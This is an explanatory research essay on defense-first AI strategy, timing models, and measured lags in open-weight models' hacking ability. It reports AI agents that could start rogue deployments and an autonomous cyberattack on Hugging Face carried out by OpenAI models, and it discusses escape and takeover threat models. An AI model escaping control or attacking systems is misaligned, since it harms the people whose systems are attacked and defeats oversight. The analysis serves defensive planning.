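# How long a defensive head start would need to last to secure the world against rogue AI agents

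## The question and its terms

A defense-first strategy for advanced AI is a plan to use capable AI systems to strengthen the world's protections, in areas such as software security and disease surveillance, before hostile AI agents of similar ability appear. Whether the plan can work depends on two periods. The *required time* is how long a defense takes to go from decision to working protection at the necessary *coverage*, the share of relevant systems, people or chips that the defense actually protects or observes. The *lead time* is the measured interval between one group of AI systems reaching a capability level and another group reaching it. A defense succeeds only if its required time is shorter than the lead time before a hostile agent of the relevant ability appears. For example, if a software repair needs eighteen months to reach most of the world's hospitals and a hostile agent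 arrives after six, many of those hospitals will not yet have it.

The deadline can move a little. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between a capability appearing at the frontier of AI development and becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. Slowing the capability's spread lengthens the buffer at its far end. A clear forecast lengthens it at the near end, because defenders can start before the capability exists. But a defense that itself depends on the new AI system cannot start that early, and its builders may also have to wait while the developer keeps the system in-house. Write *R* for the required time, *L* for the lead time, *W* for the advance warning and *A* for the wait for access. Then:

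- a defense that people can build without the new capability needs *R* < *L* + *W*;
- a defense that depends on the new capability needs *R* < *L* − *A*.

The *defensive head start* is the period in which defenders can use an AI capability and hostile agents or attackers cannot. It equals *L* − *A*, the lead minus the wait for access. If the lead is eight months and defenders wait five months for access, the head start is three months.

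### Agents, services and models

A *rogue agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, acts against the wishes of those responsible for it, and is not under their effective control. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files but stops when its user intervenes is not a rogue agent, because the user still controls it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities such as deception purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. "Goals" can be read the same way here, without implying an inner life.

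Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Many rogue agents would fall well short of that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This definition can include a small episode that engineers shut down the same day.

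An *AI service*, by contrast, performs a bounded task on request and has no continuing goals of its own. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives translation as the model case. The translator may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but it applies that knowledge only to the translation, and the task ends when the translation is done. The distinction matters for defense because defenders might obtain very strong abilities as services without running any open-ended agent, an idea central to Drexler's proposal to defend first. The boundary is blurry in practice. A system that searches a large program for flaws may work through thousands of steps unsupervised, but it remains a service as long as the task has an end and the operator can stop it.

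A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, because even if hosting sites delete their copies, anyone who has downloaded the model can post it again. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer cannot guarantee that later fixes reach existing copies. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose.

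The *attack surface* is the set of all points at which an attacker could enter or harm a system or a society. For a hospital, it includes the remote-login page, an old server and any employee who might open a forged email. For a country, it also includes companies that synthesize DNA to order. The *offense-defense balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. AI can shift it in either direction, since a tool that finds software flaws can help a programmer repair them or a thief exploit them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the law also constrains the two sides unequally, because a defensive AI under human direction has to stay within it and a hostile one does not.

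Balance and timing are separate questions, though they interact. If preventing an attack takes few resources, defenders can reach the necessary coverage sooner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extra time can also improve the balance, because defenders can use it to prepare for new capabilities.

### What "secure" has to mean

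How long it takes to secure the world depends on the target chosen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain that is a useful starting point for choosing one. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it dangerously, which causes an initial harm and then wider damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, gains access to an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. Society can make the dangerous use harder or less attractive, stop the emails from succeeding, or limit the damage after the files are stolen.

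The most demanding target is to prevent every intrusion. Defenders would have to close every weakness an agent could reach on every machine that matters to anyone, including machines whose owners have forgotten about them. They would then have to keep coverage near 100 percent while programmers write new code. It is hard to name any finite head start that would be long enough for this.

Preventing only catastrophes is a less demanding goal. Defenders accept that agents will sometimes break in, and concentrate on stopping break-ins from leading to mass death or the collapse of essential services. They might screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, or divide a power company's network so that an intruder in the billing office cannot reach the grid controls. Far fewer systems need protection, so the required time can be much shorter. This depends on defenders knowing which systems those are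 and protecting nearly all of them. For example, a DNA screening program does little if an agent can order from a company outside it.

A society could also aim to contain a rogue agent and recover from the damage it does. This requires detecting the agent, cutting off its access, and restoring damaged systems from backups it could not touch. Much of this preparation needs no advanced AI and can begin now, but defenders would also have to respond faster than the agent spreads, perhaps within hours. Recovery also depends on things outside the damaged system. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. They also find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, so any estimate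 of the time required for this target is rough.

### Where the required time goes

Required time has five stages. The share of time each stage takes can differ considerably between threats, such as a software *vulnerability* (a flaw that an attacker can use) and a new pathogen.

1. **Finding the weakness.** A researcher discovers the flaw in the code, or a laboratory identifies the pathogen.
2. **Designing the remedy.** Programmers write a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability. For the pathogen, scientists develop and test a vaccine.
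3. **Producing it.** Copying a patch costs almost nothing. Making billions of vaccine doses takes factories.
4. **Deploying it.** Each operator has to install the patch, and each patient has to receive the dose.
5. **Maintaining it.** New code brings new flaws, and pathogens evolve.

The durations of the first four stages add up when each stage has to finish before the next begins. Planners can sometimes overlap them, for instance by building vaccine factories before anyone knows which vaccine they will make. The maintenance stage never finishes. Defenders have to repair new weaknesses at least as fast as attackers can find and use them, so a defense that was ready on time can still fail a year later.

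The stages can advance at different speeds, so fast progress on one can leave the whole slow. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how long thousands of organizations would take to install the repairs. The researchers also say that coordinated effort could improve some protections against the theft of AI models fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Deployment also takes longer the higher the coverage, so an estimate of the required time is of little use unless it specifies the coverage.

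### Three origins, three clocks

How long defenders have depends on where the rogue agent comes from. It could be a frontier developer's own system, or it could run on stolen weights or on an open-weight model released after more capable models exist.

If a developer loses control of its own system, the danger can begin before the capability spreads to anyone else. The hostile agent is the strongest available model, so the head start is close to zero. The developer has only the time between building the model and losing control of it, and defenders outside the company may have no head start because they may not know the model exists.

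This case is no longer hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information or leave the exercise without public notice, so the assessment rests on what they agreed to share. On July 16, the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

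Keeping a dangerous model in-house does not remove this problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worried about releasing their strongest internal systems. Withholding such a model keeps it from criminals, but also from hospitals and software maintainers, who would have weaker tools than the agent if an agent escaped. *L* is then near zero and *A* is large, so the only defenses available are those that people started early and could build without the new model.

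If a model is stolen, the defenders' head start runs from when the model exists until the thief has copied the weights and found enough computing power to run them. That could be a year or a week, and nobody can predict it from a trend because it depends on one company's security. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers. Weights have leaked, however. Bernardi and colleagues note that the weights of Meta's Llama model were online a week after Meta gave researchers access on request. A stolen model is at first a tool, and becomes a rogue agent only if the thief loses control of it. Thieves may well be careless, since they face none of the legal or commercial pressure that makes developers more cautious.

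For an open-weight model, the head start lasts from when a capability first appears at the frontier until someone publishes a downloadable model that matches it. Researchers can measure this interval, and estimates range from a few months to about a year. It closes because better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge lower the cost of reproducing a capability after its first demonstration, so more actors find it worth acquiring (Sytsma 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*). The relevant threshold is therefore a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a power grid. Defenders may have much better models by the time that level becomes public, but the older capability is still dangerous wherever they have not used their head start to build defenses.

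Developers can shorten the open-weight clock without stealing weights through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. US security agencies accuse six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company can distill a model as soon as it can query it, so when a model is opened to customers, imitators can start work the same day defenders get access.

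### Rogue agents and misuse

Much of the evidence about AI-enabled attacks concerns *misuse*, in which a person directs an AI system to cause harm and the system does roughly what that person wants. A rogue agent carries out attacks that the people responsible for it do not want and cannot effectively stop. Misuse can lead to a rogue agent. For example, someone might set an agent loose to extort money, then find that it keeps attacking new targets after they order it to stop.

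Evidence from misuse also applies to rogue agents when it concerns the systems under attack. An installed patch closes the same hole to a criminal and to an agent, and a hospital that takes a year to install it is exposed to both in the meantime. Figures on how quickly defenders find vulnerabilities, fix them and deploy the fixes are therefore useful for both problems.

Evidence about attackers' behavior carries over less well. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish making a harmful act difficult from deterring it with a credible threat of punishment. Prison deters some criminals but has no obvious equivalent for a software agent. A rogue agent inside an AI company may also begin with access that an outside criminal would have to gain. But some defenses may work better against agents than against people. Bengio and colleagues report that models tested in 2025 could not reliably pass the identity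 checks needed to rent cloud computers. A criminal can use an accomplice's passport. Newer models may do better, so this advantage could be temporary.

Estimates of available time need the most care, because misuse and escape can begin at different times. Most misuse begins after a capability has spread, so the lag between frontier and open-weight models is a reasonable guide to when it will start. An agent can escape from its developer before that lag has passed. Toner explicitly limits the adaptation-buffer argument to misuse, and is much less confident that gradual adaptation would help against AI systems more capable than people, because humanity has no experience with that kind of problem.

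## Drexler's proposal to defend first, and Byrnes's objection

Drexler's proposal, like Toner's doubt about gradual adaptation, concerns AI systems more capable than people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that people could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values, provided strong defenses are in place first. Building those defenses would take superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The argument therefore depends on getting that ability without creating the danger the defenses are meant to prevent.

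### Services before agents

Drexler describes AI research as many separate tasks, such as designing or testing a neural network, that developers automate piece by piece. In a 2018 talk, he noted that software already outperformed human designers at some of this work. As the automated share grows, progress speeds up without any single system having to rewrite itself. This produces a growing range of AI services, including services that build new ones. By the time anyone could build a superintelligent agent, they would already have superintelligent services for engineering, planning and security.

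This changes the usual story of an AI takeover. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent with "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategy. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. A brilliant hacking agent therefore does not have a superpower if defenders have equally good tools and have had longer to use them.

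Since 2024, Drexler has described in his essay series *AI Prospects* how AI services could handle very large projects. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* models the approach on human institutions, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no one person understands everything about them. Several AI systems propose competing plans, others look for flaws, people choose, and specialized systems carry out the pieces within fixed budgets. Drexler argues that bounded tasks of this kind give a system no general reason to gather power or protect itself, since it can finish a bridge design on time and within budget without doing either.

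The proposal's weak point is that nothing in the technology makes anyone build the defenses first. Drexler says only that services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents, and accepts that the same services could build such agents. Developers already run agents that METR thought capable of small rogue deployments, and nothing like Drexler's defenses exists yet. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes today's "agentic" systems as ways of organizing work on set tasks, not as systems with goals of their own. That fits most everyday use, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that such systems do not always stay within the task. Defenders will have a head start only if someone uses the best services for defense while comparable agents are still under control.

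### What the defenses must do

Drexler lists four things that a secure world would need:

1. A design contest, in which some AI systems invent attacks and others improve the defenses until they win by an ample margin.
2. Deployment of the winning defenses before the threat arrives, with more equipment and computing power than they strictly need.
3. Continuing surveillance of physical activity, thorough enough to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do.
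4. Continuing enforcement, which uses that information to stop threats.

A simulated contest could give the attackers more favorable laws of physics and the defenders far larger quantities of everything. If the defenders won even against weapons better than real physics allows, they could be fairly confident about real ones. Drexler wants the search to cover nearly everything that technology could ever allow, at least on paper.

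The four jobs run on very different timescales. The contest runs mostly on computers, so better AI should shorten it a lot, but deployment needs factories, installers and permission. Surveillance and enforcement never end. In the later essays, Drexler expects AI to speed up deployment too, by expanding *implementation capacity*, his term for the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. But the defense then depends on the new capability, so the harder of the two timing conditions applies: *R* < *L* − *A*.

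*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) suggests a partial way around this. Governments could keep their current policies while preparing detailed plans for a late switch to defense, when the risks become hard to ignore. Planning doesn't require superintelligence, so governments could do it during the warning period *W*. This could save months of argument about what to build. The defenses would still have to be built, though, and Drexler describes the 2019 list itself as an abstract sketch of a process and a goal.

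### Structured transparency

Surveillance that could limit every untrusted actor would also be very useful to a tyrant. Drexler's answer is *structured transparency*, which means controlling exactly who gets what information and under what conditions. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) credits him with the name in its acknowledgments.

Ordinary disclosure tends to reveal too much. Suppose a DNA supplier shows an inspector its order book to prove that it has sold nothing dangerous. The inspector also learns about customers' unpublished research and can keep a copy. *Security without Dystopia* (2024) outlines a system with tighter controls. Applied to a rogue agent that orders parts of a dangerous virus from several suppliers, it would work like this:

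1. AI systems inside a sealed computing environment receive the suppliers' full records, along with other relevant data.
2. They can follow any clue, but can send out only a specific warning, for example that five particular orders fit together. Other customers' data stays inside.
3. Human investigators can then ask questions, but only about that case.
4. The system limits the number and scope of the questions, so nobody can reconstruct the whole database by asking about each customer in turn.
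5. Strong evidence unlocks more information, such as the buyer's identity, much as a court can issue a subpoena.
6. The officials responsible receive the relevant findings and can stop the shipments.

Designers can also make access expire after a set time, split the key needed for an intrusive search among several institutions, and let overseers withdraw permissions after an abuse.

Drexler's precedents come from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to surveillance flights with restricted cameras, limited inspections of missile factories, and satellite observation of missile silos. Each side could check the other's compliance without learning all its secrets, which is encouraging because the two governments trusted each other so little. But unlike a large, fixed silo, a rogue agent can move between rented computers, so the nearest equivalent may be to monitor the chips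 it runs on.

*Security without Dystopia* lists complexity, reliability and trust as problems that get worse as the system grows, and the 2020 paper says its methods are not complete solutions. Someone also has to oversee the sealed environment, and that overseer may end up knowing more than any of the agencies under supervision. *Defense-favoured coordination* proposes that AI systems act as trusted intermediaries for sensitive information, provided that they are secure enough. Rogue agents make this condition demanding, because one that broke into the intermediary would have access to everyone's secrets. The human checks in steps 3 to 5 protect privacy by slowing investigators down, and a fast-moving agent could use the delay.

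### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Byrnes asks whether powerful AGIs that behave well would protect the world from ones that do not. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives four reasons they may fail: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good systems, defenders may lack resources, and it may be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from existing. It adds that better cybersecurity, global coordination and societal resilience seem unlikely to solve these problems.

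### Is attack easier than defense?

A defender has to protect many points, while an attacker may need to breach only one. Drexler replies that a defender can make up for this by deploying on a much larger scale. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that the idea of a "defense-dominant" technology is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale. Even if it costs ten dollars to block one dollar's worth of attack, a defender who spends a thousand times as much as the attacker can still win.

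States may hesitate to build on that scale because their rivals could mistake the buildup for preparation to attack. A contributor to the discussion of *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, paraphrasing Drexler, suggests that better verification could make it easier to tell defensive buildups from offensive ones. This could remove one reason for governments to delay their defenses, though verification wouldn't restrain a rogue agent, which isn't party to any treaty.

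How much quantity helps varies by domain. Software patches are easy to copy, and defenders can prove mathematically that some programs are immune to certain attacks, but extra spending may do little to make owners install patches sooner. Power stations and other physical sites are easier to defend in some ways, since they can be guarded and disconnected from networks, but spare equipment takes time to manufacture.

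Biology currently strongly favors the attacker. A small group could release a pathogen, and a vaccine might then have to reach billions of people. Drexler would intervene earlier. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) claims that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. That could work even if nobody could stop the pandemic once it began. But most of the difficulty is in positioning the AI, because the monitoring would have to reach even small DNA-making machines in private laboratories.

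Defense against manipulation is harder to assess. Officials can authenticate their messages and train staff to expect deception, but nobody can inspect every private conversation, and few people would want that. Another idea is to deny a rogue agent money by having well-behaved AI systems take the lawful work it could otherwise be paid for. The agent could still steal or commit fraud, and it may not need much money anyway.

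Strong defenses in one domain do not make up for weak ones in another if a single successful route is enough for a catastrophe. Layers of defense help when an attack must get through several of them. Suppose an agent must steal money, recruit an accomplice and get a DNA order past a screener, and each obstacle stops 80 percent of attempts. If the failures are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. An agent that can do the same damage from one hacked control room faces only one such obstacle, and 20 in 100 attempts succeed.

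### Trust, law and money

A defending AI is of little use if people won't let it act. Drexler agrees that nobody should simply trust a superintelligent system, but argues that they don't need to. The planners and critics described above are reliable as a group because they check one another and no single component is critical. Drexler also argues that strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for people to choose among options that AI systems prepare, while fast tactical responses can be left to machines.

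A rogue agent could make that distinction hard to maintain. Defenders may have to disconnect a hospital network or a large cloud provider within minutes, despite the serious consequences. People would need to authorize this in advance, which takes the trust that Byrnes argues may be missing. On a smaller scale, banks already let software block suspicious card payments before any employee has looked at them, because customers can tolerate the occasional mistake. A system that can shut down a hospital's network would probably need many more trials before people trusted it.

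Drexler concedes much of this in a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*. He writes that the key challenge is getting from competition to cooperation, rather than technical feasibility, when governments do not understand their options, their institutions aim at winning, and each side fears that the other will exploit any concession. The essay is about great powers, but a defense that crosses borders would face the same obstacles.

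Defenders face legal limits as well as a shortage of resources. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but usually may not break into anyone else's. Police generally act within their own territory, and an army that disables a server abroad risks a war. But a rogue agent can use stolen money and hacked machines in any country. If an agent has broken no law yet and its owner sees no danger, it may be unclear who has authority to stop it.

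Defenders have advantages, including legal income, staff and the cooperation of the authorities. Drexler expects civilization to be able to mobilize enormous resources for a goal this important. He may be right about the total, but a town's water utility still has to pay for its security out of this year's budget. Legislators can provide money and new powers, but this takes time, and some legal limits are worth keeping. A law that let defensive AI enter any private computer would remove an obstacle to defense, but it would also create much of the danger that structured transparency is supposed to avoid.

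### Does prevention have to be drastic?

Even a good defense could fail if it faces too many dangerous systems. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that if developers can make AGI follow its user's intentions but nobody stops others from building more, the number of AGIs that can improve themselves will grow. Small risks from each system would then add up. If a hundred such systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year would be about 63 percent. This may be tolerable if the world can contain an escaped agent, but if one escape can be fatal, defenders have to prevent nearly all of them.

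In the abstract of his post, Byrnes describes three extreme measures that might work: forcibly preventing the creation of all AGIs, relying on friendly AGIs that are not *corrigible* (their makers cannot correct them or switch them off), or building a massive defense after an AGI-related catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely because safe and powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and a mistake could be disastrous.

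Drexler hopes for something milder, in which hostile agents can exist but cannot threaten anyone's physical security. But according to the 2019 report, crude defenses might need forceful intervention or strict limits on the physical resources people may have. A system that watched every gene synthesizer on Earth and could shut any of them down would be drastic by today's standards, and Drexler acknowledges that such power immediately suggests dystopian possibilities. On this point, Byrnes and Drexler may be closer than they first appear. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguishes controlling the world forever from preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future, and thinks the more limited aim might be much easier. That aim is also closer to Drexler's proposal.

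One objection in the discussion of *Drexler on AI Risk* is that AI may develop unevenly, which could undermine deterrence. Drexler later answered, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), that nobody can be confident of winning, so pursuing dominance is a bad gamble. That argument might persuade a government, but it is less reassuring about a rogue agent that expects to be shut down, because even a poor chance of success could serve its goals better than waiting. Drexler also expects the world's combined AI capacity to greatly exceed that of any single system. This helps only if the rest of the world has systems of similar quality, which may not be true when an agent escapes from its developer.

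### What more time would settle

A simple model helps separate the disagreements about time from the rest. Let *a* be the time an AI attacker needs to develop an attack, *d* the time an AI defender needs to develop the defense, and *g* how long after the attacker the defender starts, which is negative if the defender starts first. The defense is ready in time if *g* + *d* < *a*. If the attack takes six months to develop and the defense takes nine, the defender has to start more than three months before the attacker.

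If attackers' only advantage is speed, a head start can therefore make up for it. But if every new generation of AI makes new attacks possible, defenders need those three months each time. More time would also help with budgets, legal authority and the testing that might earn people's trust. On these points, Drexler and Byrnes disagree about how quickly institutions can move, and they could in principle settle that with evidence.

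Other disagreements would remain even with unlimited time. Some attacks may have no affordable defense. People may also refuse, for good reasons, to give anyone the monitoring powers that a complete defense needs. And some AI owners may want their systems to take over. Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control. If so, a world that had dealt with every rogue agent would still need defenses against people.

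Neither Drexler's 2019 chapter on defense nor the abstract of Byrnes's post estimates how long it would take to defend the world against rogue agents. The closest thing to an estimate is a footnote in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, where Drexler writes, without giving a calculation, that AI-driven changes in military posture might take "years rather than decades" and could be compressed into months. He is describing states that reorganize their forces with the help of very advanced AI, so the footnote is at best a rough guide to the time required under favorable conditions, and it does not estimate how long the lead will be.

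## How long leading AI systems stay ahead

The lead time is easier to measure than the required time, because researchers can give the same tests to models whose release dates they know. They measure the lag as the time between a later model's release and the release of the first frontier model to reach the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag on an index of general ability. On November 4, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, was 175 days behind. Two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind.

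Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, counted on December 3. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a head start, because during those 64 days people could get that level of ability only from a company that could monitor their use and cut them off. The 93-day figure is the age of the best downloadable ability on December 3, a count that rises by one each day until someone publishes a stronger model.

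Errors in the scores also cause errors in the estimated lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months before Kimi K2.6 came out. If the true score was 148.4, GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months before the release. If it was 159.3, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, then OpenAI's best model, and there was hardly any lag. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in the scale would move every model's score together.

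Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI estimated that the average general lag was four months from January to May 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated about three months in an analysis in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

### Lags in hacking ability

General scores mix many subjects, but a rogue agent mostly needs hacking skills to spread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It uses 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and several *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On a range called The Last Ones, the model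 starts with access to a small company network of about 20 machines and works through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

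AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But a rogue agent would need both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide to when a downloadable model could run a whole attack without help. The ranges also make attacks easier than they would be on a defended network, because nobody responds to the attacks and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

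In October, Epoch AI put the lead at 6 to 7 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the index, above GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and just below GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

AISI's and Epoch AI's figures overlap and come from different models and tests, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October. Epoch AI also counts back from October instead of from the release of GLM-5.3, so its figure includes any weeks between the two. Both organizations date the closed models by their release, so a defender who got access on release day would have had about half a year before anyone could download an equivalent.

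### What the Kimi K3 test adds

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. At first, the lag behind US models seemed to have nearly vanished. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US leaders had been taking comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, but Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites.

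The hacking results were very different. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which each model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and must turn each flaw into an *exploit*, a working means of attack. The best US models achieved the most serious result, control over what the target computer runs, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

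On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected defenders, was the first model to finish the attack, and AISI reported this in April. Kimi K3 was therefore only three to four months behind Mythos Preview if one success is enough, but the lag was longer if an attacker needs a method that usually works, because the best closed models finished in six or seven of ten attempts.

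In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the leading AI systems overall, and at least four. UK AISI and CAISI do not estimate the gap in months.

The lag therefore varies by skill, which a single number doesn't show. Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in web design than in hacking. By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model's hacking to a closed model from February 2026 but its overall ability to one from December 2025. The Decoder discusses distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling an Anthropic model. A model trained this way would probably learn less about tasks that the other model refuses to do.

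Developers can also deliberately widen the hacking lag. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the filtering. It still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability without stopping it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the same model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of general command-line work. Raschka's 64 days are therefore a poor estimate of the head start against hacking by this model, which could be considerably longer. Defenders shouldn't rely on a longer head start, because the next developer may not filter anything.

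Most people also cannot run an advanced model as soon as it can be downloaded. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3, which rules out someone with only a home computer. A criminal group with stolen cloud accounts could still run it, as could an agent that has broken into a data center. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less. The lead is therefore longer than the measured lag for threats that need many attackers, but it may not be for a threat that needs only one.

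Price is not a major obstacle either. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The pace at the frontier

A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves quickly, and Mowshowitz writes that "the months are denser now." AISI measures the pace by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that a model can complete. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

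AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The estimates rest on few models, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. But AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and the two strongest models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend.

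If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month lead lets defenders use systems that can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as an attacker's can. If it doubles every eight months, those tasks would be only 1.7 times as long. This advantage helps with work that depends on having the better model, such as finding a flaw before the attacker does, but not where a repair has yet to be installed.

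Fast progress also makes slow defenses go out of date. An eighteen-month program would span almost four doublings. If the trend held, agents at the end of the program could handle tasks about fourteen times as long as agents could at the start, so its planners would have to design for attackers more capable than any yet seen.

Recent results suggest that this worry is realistic. After Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones in April, AISI built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

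Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help, and that the speed of progress surprised AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra was already on Epoch AI's index on October 23, 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, a downloadable model with similar hacking ability would appear by late February 2027 at the shorter lag, or by late May at the longer one. AISI warns that its measurements cannot be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match the latest jumps, so these dates are an extrapolation. A defense that takes a year to deploy would not be ready by even the later date.

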